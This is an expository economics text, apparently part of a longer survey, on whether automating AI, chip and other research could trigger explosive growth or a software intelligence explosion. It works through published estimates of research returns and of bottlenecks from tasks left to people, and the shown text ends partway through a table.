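The full model adds goods production and research in the rest of the economy. A richer economy buys more chips, so the AI workforce is proportional to S times H times output. We can then trace a 1% increase in the AI workforce through one round of the feedback.

Suppose AI does a share f_Y of the tasks that people used to do to make goods. If workers' share of income is 1 − α, a 1 percent larger AI workforce directly raises output by (1 − α)·f_Y percent. The economy invests some of the extra output in ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles, which multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − α), as in the Cobb-Douglas economy of the previous section. The two factors cancel, so output rises by f_Y percent in total.

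In software and chip research, the same 1% eventually adds f_S/β_S percent to S and f_H/β_H percent to H. In all other research, where AI does a share f_A of the tasks, it adds f_A/β_A percent to the general stock of ideas. Investment in ordinary capital again multiplies the effect on output by 1/(1 − α). All these gains enlarge the AI workforce in proportion, so they can be added up. Growth explodes if

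f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/[(1 − α)β_A] > 1

Davidson and colleagues set β_A to 3.1 and workers' share of income to 0.6. The table shows what each kind of automation contributes.

| Work that AI does | Contribution if AI does all of it | Share needed if AI does no other work |
|---|---|---|
| Making goods | 1 | Borderline even at 100% |
| Software research | 1 | Borderline even at 100% |
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
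| Other research | 0.54 | Impossible |

The four contributions add up to 7.54. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, that share has to exceed 1/7.54, or 13%, for growth to become explosive. If AI works only in software and chip research, the threshold is 17%.

The borderline result for goods matches the earlier case in which machines make everything, including more machines. Those machines sustain exponential growth without new ideas, but growth accelerates only with some technological progress. Similarly, if AI does all software research, automating even a small part of any other work moves the economy past the threshold.

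Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, that automating a task in chip research matters about ten times as much as automating one in goods production. The formula gives a ratio of five. Ten is closer to the ratio between chip research and research in the rest of the economy.

### How much the 13% depends on

Chips account for two thirds of the 7.54 total. If β were 1 for chips, as it is for software, the threshold for equal automation everywhere would be 28% instead of 13%. If both sectors had the economy-wide β of 3.1, the threshold would be 46%. The low threshold depends heavily on chip research staying as productive as it has been in the past.

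It also depends on the Cobb-Douglas function, in which the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, so a task keeps the same share of income no matter how cheap it becomes. If AI did 13% of the tasks that people used to do in making goods, and markets were competitive, 13% of what workers would otherwise receive would go to AI, or about 8% of the value of output. That is more than four times the present share of information-processing equipment in the United States. An economy could therefore use AI for many small jobs and still be well below the threshold.

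When σ is below 1, the feedback weakens as AI becomes abundant. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important but find that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them.

Automation could also have a large effect below the threshold. If the population is growing, economic growth there settles at a constant rate, which rises steeply as the sum approaches 1. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks would double long-run growth, and that automating another five percentage points would make it explosive.

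### A singularity in six years

The formula determines whether growth explodes, but not when. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. The sum is then

1 + 0.05 · (1 + 5 + 0.54) = 1.33

and output becomes infinite within six years.

The examples in earlier sections took decades or centuries because ideas started out growing by only a few percent a year. In these equations, multiplying all the initial growth rates by ten makes the singularity arrive in a tenth of the time. Davidson and colleagues calibrated the simulation to recent trends in AI, where progress is much faster than in the economy as a whole. For example, they report in their column that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, and that the world's stock of AI computing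 power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

Part of the growth in computing power comes from companies spending a rising share of their money on chips, and that share can't rise indefinitely. The simulation also leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that people still do, and it starts with software research fully automated. Davidson and colleagues describe it as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and add that if the sum were only slightly above 1, output might take many decades to become infinite.

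### Software research with a fixed stock of chips

The software loop is the fastest of these because nobody has to build anything physical. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether software progress could keep accelerating with the amount of hardware held constant, which they call a software intelligence explosion. Their definition of software includes training methods, data and the tools that a model uses.

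Their argument has two steps. First, soon after AI becomes able to do all AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would speed up immediately. Second, each improvement in efficiency would let the same chips run still more researchers. With C for the fixed amount of computing power, the number of researchers is C·S, and

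growth rate of S ∝ C^λ · S^(λ − β_S)

This loop has the same form as the one in which output pays for research machines, but here better software increases the number of researchers directly. Progress accelerates if λ/β_S exceeds 1. Papers on this subject usually call this ratio r and define it as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total past research effort doubles.

Eth and Davidson compared the rate of software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that the computing power needed to run a system with a given accuracy fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, which means efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Eth and Davidson concluded that software in several fields had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which implies an r above 1.

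Eth and Davidson then considered two obstacles: AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking, and training a new model can take months. They expect both to slow progress but not necessarily to stop it from accelerating, because better algorithms have also reduced the computation needed for experiments and training. After allowing for limits on experiments, they consider an r between 0.5 and 2 reasonable. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Both ranges include 1, in line with the borderline value of β_S = 1 in the larger model.

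Even a small contribution from chips could then be decisive. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) also estimated r for chip research. They started from about 5, which corresponds to a β of 0.2. If thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research, automating all of that thinking gives an r of 3. They doubled this because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, then lowered it to about 4 because chip research is getting harder.

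They add up the r values of the loops, as in the formula above, and give rough probabilities that AI progress would accelerate if people did nothing to slow it down:

- about 50% with software alone
- about 75% with software and chip design
- about 90% if AI and robots also build the chips

The last two are less than certain, despite the high r for chips, partly because some experts think chip technology is approaching physical limits. The loops could also fail together. If more intelligence doesn't help much with research, for example, r is lower for all of them.

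Software can improve explosively without causing explosive economic growth. If AI did only software research, S could rise without limit while the output of everything else stayed on its old path. For economic growth to explode, AI also has to make goods, improve chips or do other research.

### The time from one generation to the next

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, so each improvement in software immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, people or machines have to design, train and test a new AI system before it can do any research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this delay the generation time and shows that output of any kind can become infinite in finite time only if that delay shrinks towards zero fast enough.

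If each generation takes at least a week, only finitely many fit into a decade, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. Suppose the growth rate of software is proportional to its level, S, and starts at 100% a year. In the continuous equation, S becomes infinite after one year. If each improvement instead takes a year to have any effect, S goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years. S never becomes infinite in this case, but its growth keeps accelerating.

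Ord retells an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems taking over the research behind Moore's law. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the faster researchers complete the next in one year, the one after in six months, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take just under four years. From then on, speed doubles every month, which is exponential growth by a factor of about 4,000 a year.

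Ord expects something similar in practice. Growth would accelerate as AI replaced people in research and the generation time fell, then become roughly exponential once that time could fall no further, and finally level off near some limit on what the technology can do. He considers accelerating growth without a singularity the default outcome. In growth-theory terms, a sum above 1 would then mean only a temporary acceleration.

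How long the acceleration lasts depends on which feedback loop drives it. Ord suggests that AI might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds and improve model training in months, but that replacing today's most advanced chip-printing machines with a new generation could take decades. Chip research contributes most to the formula of Davidson and colleagues, but each round of improvement in it takes longer than in most other areas. The 20% threshold for chip research alone is therefore poor evidence that an explosion would happen soon.

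Ord also warns against predicting a singularity from an r measured over a limited period. The formula assumes that r is the same at every level of technology. If r changes as technology advances, returns could later strengthen or weaken enough to change the outcome, so current data can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. But he doesn't find growth without a singularity reassuring, because AI that made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, would still produce a decade of progress every year.

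### Is cheaper AI the same as more capable AI?

Efficiency improvements let an AI system do the same work with less computing power, while capability improvements let it do work it could not do before. Eth and Davidson consider efficiency improvements much easier to measure. As an example, they ask how anyone could quantify the difference between the language model GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by training the same model to hold a useful conversation.

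Developers can partly convert gains in efficiency into gains in capability. If training becomes cheaper, they can train a larger model for the same money, and larger models can usually do more. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill rely on this kind of equivalence: they count an improvement as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling efficiency would.

Ord points out that the software-only equation contains only efficiency. It describes a growing number of AI researchers who need not become more intelligent, so he calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he doubts that unlimited computing power would make current kinds of AI good at everything, especially in fields where answers are hard to check.

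Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating efficiency and capability as interchangeable. If they were, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore applies the task model to AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

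The table shows how the two interact at σ = 0.5 in a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers. Each entry is the number of human researchers it would take to do the same amount of research without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Computing power equal to 1,000 researchers | Equal to 10,000 | Equal to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 11,000 | 55,000 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 11,000 | 101,000 |

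In the top row, which matches the earlier example with half the tasks automated, efficiency rises a hundredfold but research only doubles. In the first column, AI learns to do almost every task, but research doesn't increase because the laboratory has no more computing power than before and can only spread the same AI labour over more tasks. The same shortage limited continuous automation in an earlier section, where the economy could not build machines fast enough.

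In Tadepalli's model, a 1% advance in AI technology makes AI η percent more efficient and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. With fixed numbers of people and chips, progress accelerates only if both of these conditions hold:

λη/β > 1

λμ/[(1 − σ)β] > 1

The first ratio, which Tadepalli calls the efficiency returns, compares growth in the AI workforce with the rising difficulty of research. The second, the capability returns, makes the same comparison for the ceiling that human tasks impose. The smaller ratio determines how growth changes in the long run, so a high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other. If AI could do every research task, a case the model doesn't cover, the ceiling would disappear and only the first ratio would matter.

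### What recent AI progress implies

To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli combined four measures of how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance falls. They imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. The staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so the ratio of the two growth rates, in logarithms, is 1.07, which is barely enough for acceleration.

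For the capability returns, Tadepalli used data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. He inferred from the distribution of times people need for METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that was still beyond it. At σ = 0.61, the capability returns come to 3.45, well above the threshold.

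Each of these inputs is uncertain. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, only the capability condition held. The 49% depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, so he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the combinations, which is the more robust result.

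Capability may be more of a constraint than this estimate suggests. The estimate assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI and that METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are typical of AI research. Ord argues that a model could have an infinite time horizon on such tasks and still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. If some research tasks are short but require skills that the tests don't measure, the share of work left to people may be falling more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

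The model may also understate what AI could do. If AI became much better than any person at choosing research directions, Tadepalli would count this only as greater efficiency on that one task. But he also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which he considers one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion.

The efficiency estimate has a different weakness. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that studies of the software loop have so far relied on flawed data and models. This matters because the estimates of efficiency growth in Tadepalli's sources range from 9% to more than 200% a year. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, but all but a factor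 of 2.6 came from changes that help more as models use more computing power.

If that lowest estimate is right, the efficiency returns are about 0.1 instead of 1.07, and software progress would slow quickly once computing power stopped growing. The case for an explosion would then depend on software and chips advancing together, because growing computing power would keep making new algorithms worthwhile.

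## How fast do the returns to research diminish?

Across the US economy, a permanent 1% rise in research effort eventually raises productivity by about a third of a percent, or about 0.6% after correcting for the falling average ability of researchers. Central estimates for software range from about 0.8% to 3.5%, but most are too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above 1%. All these estimates are for research done mainly by people, and AI could change some of the reasons ideas get harder to find.

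### Comparing research effort with progress

On a balanced growth path, λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. Therefore

λ/β = (growth rate of technology)/(growth rate of research effort)

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) collected data on technology and research effort for the American economy and for various industries, products and firms. They measured technology for the whole economy by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. To measure research effort, they divided spending on research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education, a proxy for researchers' wages.

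Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew by 5.15% a year and productivity by 1.41%, so productivity grew 0.27 times as fast as research effort. Over the whole period, research effort rose nearly thirtyfold and productivity about 2.5-fold. Bloom and colleagues instead divided the growth rate of technology by research effort to get research productivity, then compared how fast research productivity fell with how fast technology advanced. If λ is 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), so this comparison gives β. Their estimate for the whole economy is about 3.1, which makes λ/β about 0.32.

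For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of transistors now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year over about four decades, faster than in the economy as a whole. But density doubled every two years (about 35% growth a year), so β is only 7/35, or 0.2, which means that each doubling of density made the next one about 15% harder.

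### Chess engines and other software

Estimating λ/β by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort can give badly wrong answers. A constant number of researchers still makes some progress, for example, so the formula would put λ/β at infinity. The formula is reliable only if effort and technology have both grown steadily for a long time, or if λ is large. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) therefore adds random shocks to the idea production function and fits it to the whole history of a technology where there is enough data.

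Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its rating gains into efficiency, counting about 100 rating points as a doubling, and measured research effort by the number of tests, or runs of test games, that its developers completed each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, a ratio of 2.4. The fitted model gives a ratio of 0.83, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. At these values, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by 31%, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by 28%. The standard error of the ratio is 0.15, so even this unusually detailed record doesn't rule out a ratio of 1.

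For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by counting how many people published papers in each field. They started with a range of possible values for λ/β, from 0.03 to 37, and calculated how far the data narrowed it.

| Software | Time for efficiency to double | λ/β | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
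| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Computer vision improved about eight times as fast as linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. But the number of authors nearly doubled every year in vision and grew by about 7% a year in linear programming, so the ratio of improvement to growth in authors is fairly close in the two fields.

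The highest estimate, for SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once), is also among the least secure. Erdil and colleagues got the two-year doubling time for these solvers by combining the usual doubling time for chips with one study's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

### Language models

Ho and Whitfill made two estimates for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. With the number of published papers as the measure of effort, the central estimate is above 1 and higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning. The other estimate uses OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing power since November 2022. In logarithms, computing grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1, which means that efficiency roughly tripled each year. Computing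 accounts for about two thirds of research costs, so Ho and Whitfill gave it a weight of 0.67. The ratio is then

λ/β = 1.1/(0.67 · 1.3 + 0.33 · 0.85) = 0.96

This ratio applies when computing power and researchers both increase. If the stock of chips is fixed, better software adds only virtual researchers, whose weight in research input is a third. Doubling their number would raise research input by 26%, and the ratio for the software loop would drop to about 0.32.

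AI research depends unusually heavily on equipment. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) estimated the idea production function for two computer-vision tasks and found that capital mattered much more than in traditional research. As other sciences adopt the same methods, their research input could grow faster, because investment can expand equipment more easily than the number of scientists. Suppose equipment grows by 3% a year and the number of researchers by 1%. Increasing the weight on equipment from 0.3 to two thirds then raises the growth of research input from 1.6% to 2.3% a year, even if λ and β stay the same.

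These calculations may also use too low a rate of software progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho estimated the rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Substituting tenfold progress into the formula for OpenAI raises λ/β from 0.96 to 2.0, with a range of 0.6 to 3.4. With a fixed stock of chips, the central figure is 0.67 and the range is 0.2 to 1.1.

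But Ho argues that some of this progress doesn't come from research effort. Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. With a small training budget, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computation to match the Transformer, and with a budget 30 times larger, it needed 26 times as much. Training larger models therefore increases the measured efficiency gain without any new ideas, so formulas that attribute the whole gain to research overstate λ/β.

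Better training data has a similar effect on the estimates. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training computation. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on data, and staff numbers and computing budgets don't fully capture this spending. If it has grown faster than the inputs Ho and Whitfill counted, the true λ/β is lower than their estimate. After considering all this, Ho came to think it less likely that software progress could keep accelerating by itself.

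### λ and β are hard to tell apart

In the American data, research effort and productivity have both risen fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.974. If both grew at exactly constant rates, doubling λ and β together would leave the predicted path unchanged, so no amount of data could distinguish their individual values. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 66 years of data contain about as much information on each parameter as three years would if the two series were uncorrelated.

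Their own fit gives a β of 5.4 and a λ of 1.3, with standard errors of 2.5 and 0.8. Their estimate of the ratio λ/β is much more precise. It is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06, after excluding the few simulations in which more research slowed progress.

The data can't rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that this measure of research has no effect on productivity. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes research drove American productivity growth must have other reasons for believing it. Such reasons are easy to find, since many of the inventions behind the growth came out of laboratories. Research and productivity both followed smooth trends, so the data would give little statistical evidence of a connection even if it were strong. In the chess data, where effort fluctuated more, the evidence that testing speeds up progress is statistically significant.

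Studies that estimate λ separately usually find it well below 1. The earlier studies listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* put it between 0.1 and 0.85. Many of them count patents, and changes in the law can affect that count. A 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves also found strongly diminishing returns to adding research effort at one moment.

A low λ would make transitions to the long-run growth rate much longer. A λ/β of 0.32 could mean that λ is 1 and β is 3.1, or that λ is 0.2 and β is about 0.6. In the semi-endogenous model, if the number of researchers grows 1% a year, half of a small gap between the current growth rate and the long-run rate closes in 69 years in the first case and about 350 years in the second.

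### Measuring research and its results

Standard counts of researchers weight them all equally, as if they were equally able. If average ability has declined, as Ekerdt and Wu argue, effective research effort has grown more slowly than the number of researchers, so each unit of effort has achieved more than the standard counts imply. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of about three fifths for λ/β implies that effective effort grew about half as fast as Bloom and colleagues assumed.

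It is also hard to know whose research produced an advance. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the falling price of light, but gave up because the decline depended on research in many areas, such as generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Language models also draw on research from other fields. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections (shortcuts between the layers of a neural network), which came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI figures leave out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would probably raise the estimate of λ/β.

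If such spillovers from advances in materials or optics contributed much of the progress in chips, automating chip research alone would achieve less than the high estimate of 5 for λ/β suggests. Progress would still depend on researchers in those other fields, unless machines replaced them too.

Research effort may also respond to progress. If companies hire more researchers when a field looks promising, effort and progress rise together even if the extra researchers contribute little. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this in the chess data, and they note that it could make their estimate too high or too low.

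Progress is also hard to measure, because economists calculate total factor productivity as a residual, which changes with their assumptions about everything else. For China from 1978 to 2004, one estimate of productivity growth is 3.6% a year, while another, based on different output figures, is near zero. For the United States, attributing part of productivity growth to a better allocation of workers leaves less to attribute to new ideas, which lowers the estimate of λ/β.

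β also depends on the unit of progress. If the usefulness of a chip rises only with the square root of its transistor density, density has to quadruple for usefulness to double. β is then 0.4 for usefulness instead of 0.2 for density, and λ/β falls from 5 to 2.5. The same question arises for AI, where the estimates measure efficiency instead of intelligence. Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so a λ/β for intelligence could be lower. On the other hand, making AI researchers more intelligent might help research much more than adding copies of them. Larger minds could therefore raise or lower the returns, and there is very little evidence on which effect is stronger.

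### Would AI relieve the burden of knowledge?

There is good evidence for the burden of knowledge. Benjamin Jones showed in 2009 that as knowledge expanded, researchers trained for longer, specialised more, worked in larger teams and reached their most productive years later. An AI able to absorb a whole field could largely avoid this burden.

This doesn't show how much of β comes from the burden. Suppose β is the sum of two parts, one from the burden and one from the shortage of easy discoveries, and AI removes the burden entirely. Starting from β = 3.1 and λ = 1, λ/β would rise above 1 only if the burden made up more than 68% of β. Starting from Ekerdt and Wu's λ/β of three fifths, the burden would have to make up more than 40%.

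Many improvements from AI would leave β unchanged. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive at every level of technology, it would raise only the constant θ in the idea production function. This would raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. To lower β, AI would have to multiply researchers' productivity by a larger factor as technology advances.

Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, built a model in which AI relieves the burden of knowledge but can still make innovation harder. AI first condenses existing knowledge, and people then use it to create new technology. More condensed knowledge gives them more to build on, but beyond a certain amount it overwhelms them. Better AI condenses knowledge further, which saves researchers effort but also filters out information that might have been useful later.

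Faster AI progress makes researchers more productive when they have either very little condensed knowledge or too much. Mi and colleagues call the range in between the AI trap. In that range, researchers would benefit from more condensed knowledge, but faster AI progress leaves them with less, which lowers their productivity.

Even in the trap, faster AI progress raises long-run growth in this model, because a larger share of the population goes into research. With a constant population, income per person grows at m/ν, where m is the growth rate of AI and ν measures how much knowledge each advance in technology adds. If AI improves by 1% a year and ν is 0.5, income per person grows by 2% a year. But this exponential growth follows from the assumption that AI improves at a constant rate forever without any investment. Mi and colleagues also assume that only people can have new ideas, so we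 can't use the model to estimate how quickly returns would diminish if machines did all the research.

### New combinations of old ideas

The economist Martin Weitzman described new ideas as combinations of existing ones. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl used this description to derive an idea production function. Someone who knows n ideas can form 2^n combinations of them, which is about a million for 20 ideas and a trillion for 40. Most combinations are useless, so the hard part is finding the few good ones.

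If the number of discoveries rises only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, it is proportional to n. If n also rises as a power of A, the idea production function is the same as in the semi-endogenous model. If discoveries instead rose with any positive power of the number of combinations, however small, A would become infinite at a finite date. AI could help researchers by giving them access to more ideas and by predicting which combinations will work. In later papers, the same economists describe how AI can rank candidates, such as molecules for a new drug, before anyone pays for expensive tests.

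Better predictions alone don't imply explosive growth. An AI that doubles the success rate of tests in every field and at every level of technology raises only θ. Explosive growth requires AI to exploit a growing number of combinations much more effectively than people do, and whether AI will do so can't be determined from the model.

AI may also change which combinations researchers try. In Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci's *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), firms choose how distant the ideas they combine are. Combining distant ideas fails more often, but success brings a larger advance and more profit. AI makes all combinations easier to find, especially distant ones. It also helps competitors, so successful firms lose their lead sooner, which gives firms less reason to risk combining distant ideas.

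In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, as AI takes over more research tasks, firms can pursue larger advances at first and then switch to smaller ones beyond some level of automation. Knowledge growth may still rise because the smaller advances come more often, but it can also peak and then decline. Because each new product in the model displaces the previous one, the result applies best to industries where firms compete in this way.

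According to Mi and colleagues, Ando and colleagues (2025) found that research in American manufacturing had become better at producing ideas that raise productivity. They attributed slower productivity growth to greater rivalry between firms and to technology becoming obsolete sooner. If they are right, part of what looks like a high β comes from firms making one another's ideas obsolete, which AI could speed up.

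Evidence on how AI changes the direction of research is mixed. In a study of scientific papers published between 1980 and 2025, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but that the range of topics has narrowed by 4.6%. AI works best where data is plentiful, which may draw researchers towards subjects that others have already explored. If many of them pursue the same ideas, λ falls.

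Hill and Stein (2026) found that after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, basic research increased more on proteins whose structure had been unknown than on those whose structure was already known. AlphaFold2 made neglected proteins easier to study by giving researchers information about them.

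## Can the tasks still left to people hold growth down?

Tasks that only people can do could keep growth close to its historical rate for decades, even if AI became extremely good at everything else. They can permanently prevent explosive growth only if machines never take over some essential tasks, or take over the last ones too slowly. The most detailed attempt to measure the pace of automation puts the American economy so close to the threshold for explosive growth that small changes in the inputs determine whether it eventually happens.

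### Unlimited output from part of the economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. In the task model, Y^ρ is a sum with one term for each task, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. In a competitive market, each task's share of that sum equals its share of income.

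Suppose the tasks that become infinitely productive earn a share s of income. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so their terms shrink to zero and Y^ρ falls to 1 − s times its old value. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives the rise in output:

(new output)/(old output) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer might account for a third of the economy, if it makes up half of all pay. At σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in all of this work would raise output by about 19%, which Jones and Tonetti round down to 18%. Spread over ten years, this would add less than two percentage points a year to growth, and then the boost would end.

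| Infinitely productive share of the economy | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The value of σ matters a great deal, and it has changed between versions of this work. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 slides used 0.5, which gives a 50% gain from cognitive work. The March draft uses 0.3. In Charles Jones's article on the same theme, published that summer, AI replaces half of all economic inputs and raises GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2.

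Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for a low σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. First, a meta-analysis by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues put the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because switching tasks from people to machines makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks are. Second, computing power has become vastly more abundant, yet its share of income in American private business has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, that share should have risen.

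The formula also leaves out the work that displaced people could do elsewhere, which would make the gains larger. It holds output from the remaining tasks fixed, so people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing once machines replace them. If they all moved to the other tasks that people do, and were as productive there as the existing workers, output would rise by 48% instead of 19% at σ = 0.3. They may be less productive than the existing workers, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two.

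### How machines took over work in the past

To judge how far weak links will limit growth, Jones and Tonetti studied how automation has contributed to it since 1950. In their model, people and machines can each do a task, and a firm switches to machines once they are cheaper. At that moment both cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machines keep improving faster than people would have. Productivity growth is then

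baseline growth + (capital's share of income) · (machine improvement − human improvement)

Here, improvement means yearly growth in how much a machine or person achieves at a given task. The baseline combines human improvement with general gains, such as higher quality.

In American private business, total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital's share of income averaged 35%. Over the same period, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. This concentrated workers on fewer tasks, which at σ = 0.3 raised output per worker by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4% a year. Labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by only 2.3% a year. That leaves a baseline of at most −0.1% a year, so machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

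These bounds assume that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour as the average task still left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that work people find hard, such as solving complex mathematical problems, tends to be easy for machines, while walking and handling objects tend to be easy for people and hard for machines.

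They then asked what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the same pace. Productivity growth in private business would have been at least 87% lower. Machines would have kept getting better at the same tasks but earned a shrinking share of income, as computers have since 2000, and the tasks still left to people would have limited output.

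### Measuring automation with ChatGPT

No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. They asked it to list at least a hundred essential tasks in each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and then to estimate how much of each task machines did at ten-year intervals. On average, the estimates for private business put the machine share of tasks at a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

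They call this step "heroic", and their robustness checks show how much their results depend on it. The table gives the minimum gap between the annual rates of machine and human improvement, in percentage points.

| Assumption | Private business | Agriculture | Computers | Retail trade | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
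| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| σ = 0.3, half as much automation | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | −1.0 |

The gap remains across a wide range of values for σ. But if machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap for private business would nearly disappear, and the 87% would fall to a few percent at most. Because these are lower bounds, automation could still have contributed much to growth, but the method could no longer show it.

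ChatGPT could easily be wrong by that much. It has to estimate, for example, what share of the work of managing a factory machines did in 1957, and someone has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to measure how much the answers vary. Repetition would reveal random errors, but not a consistent tendency to overestimate automation.

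### Three possible endings

Jones and Tonetti also built a growth model in which automation speeds itself up. A constant share of output funds research, so automating the production of goods makes research cheaper too. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. The model uses λ = 1 and β = 3, in line with the economy-wide estimates.

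The long-run result depends on the tasks that machines find hardest.

| What happens to the last tasks | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
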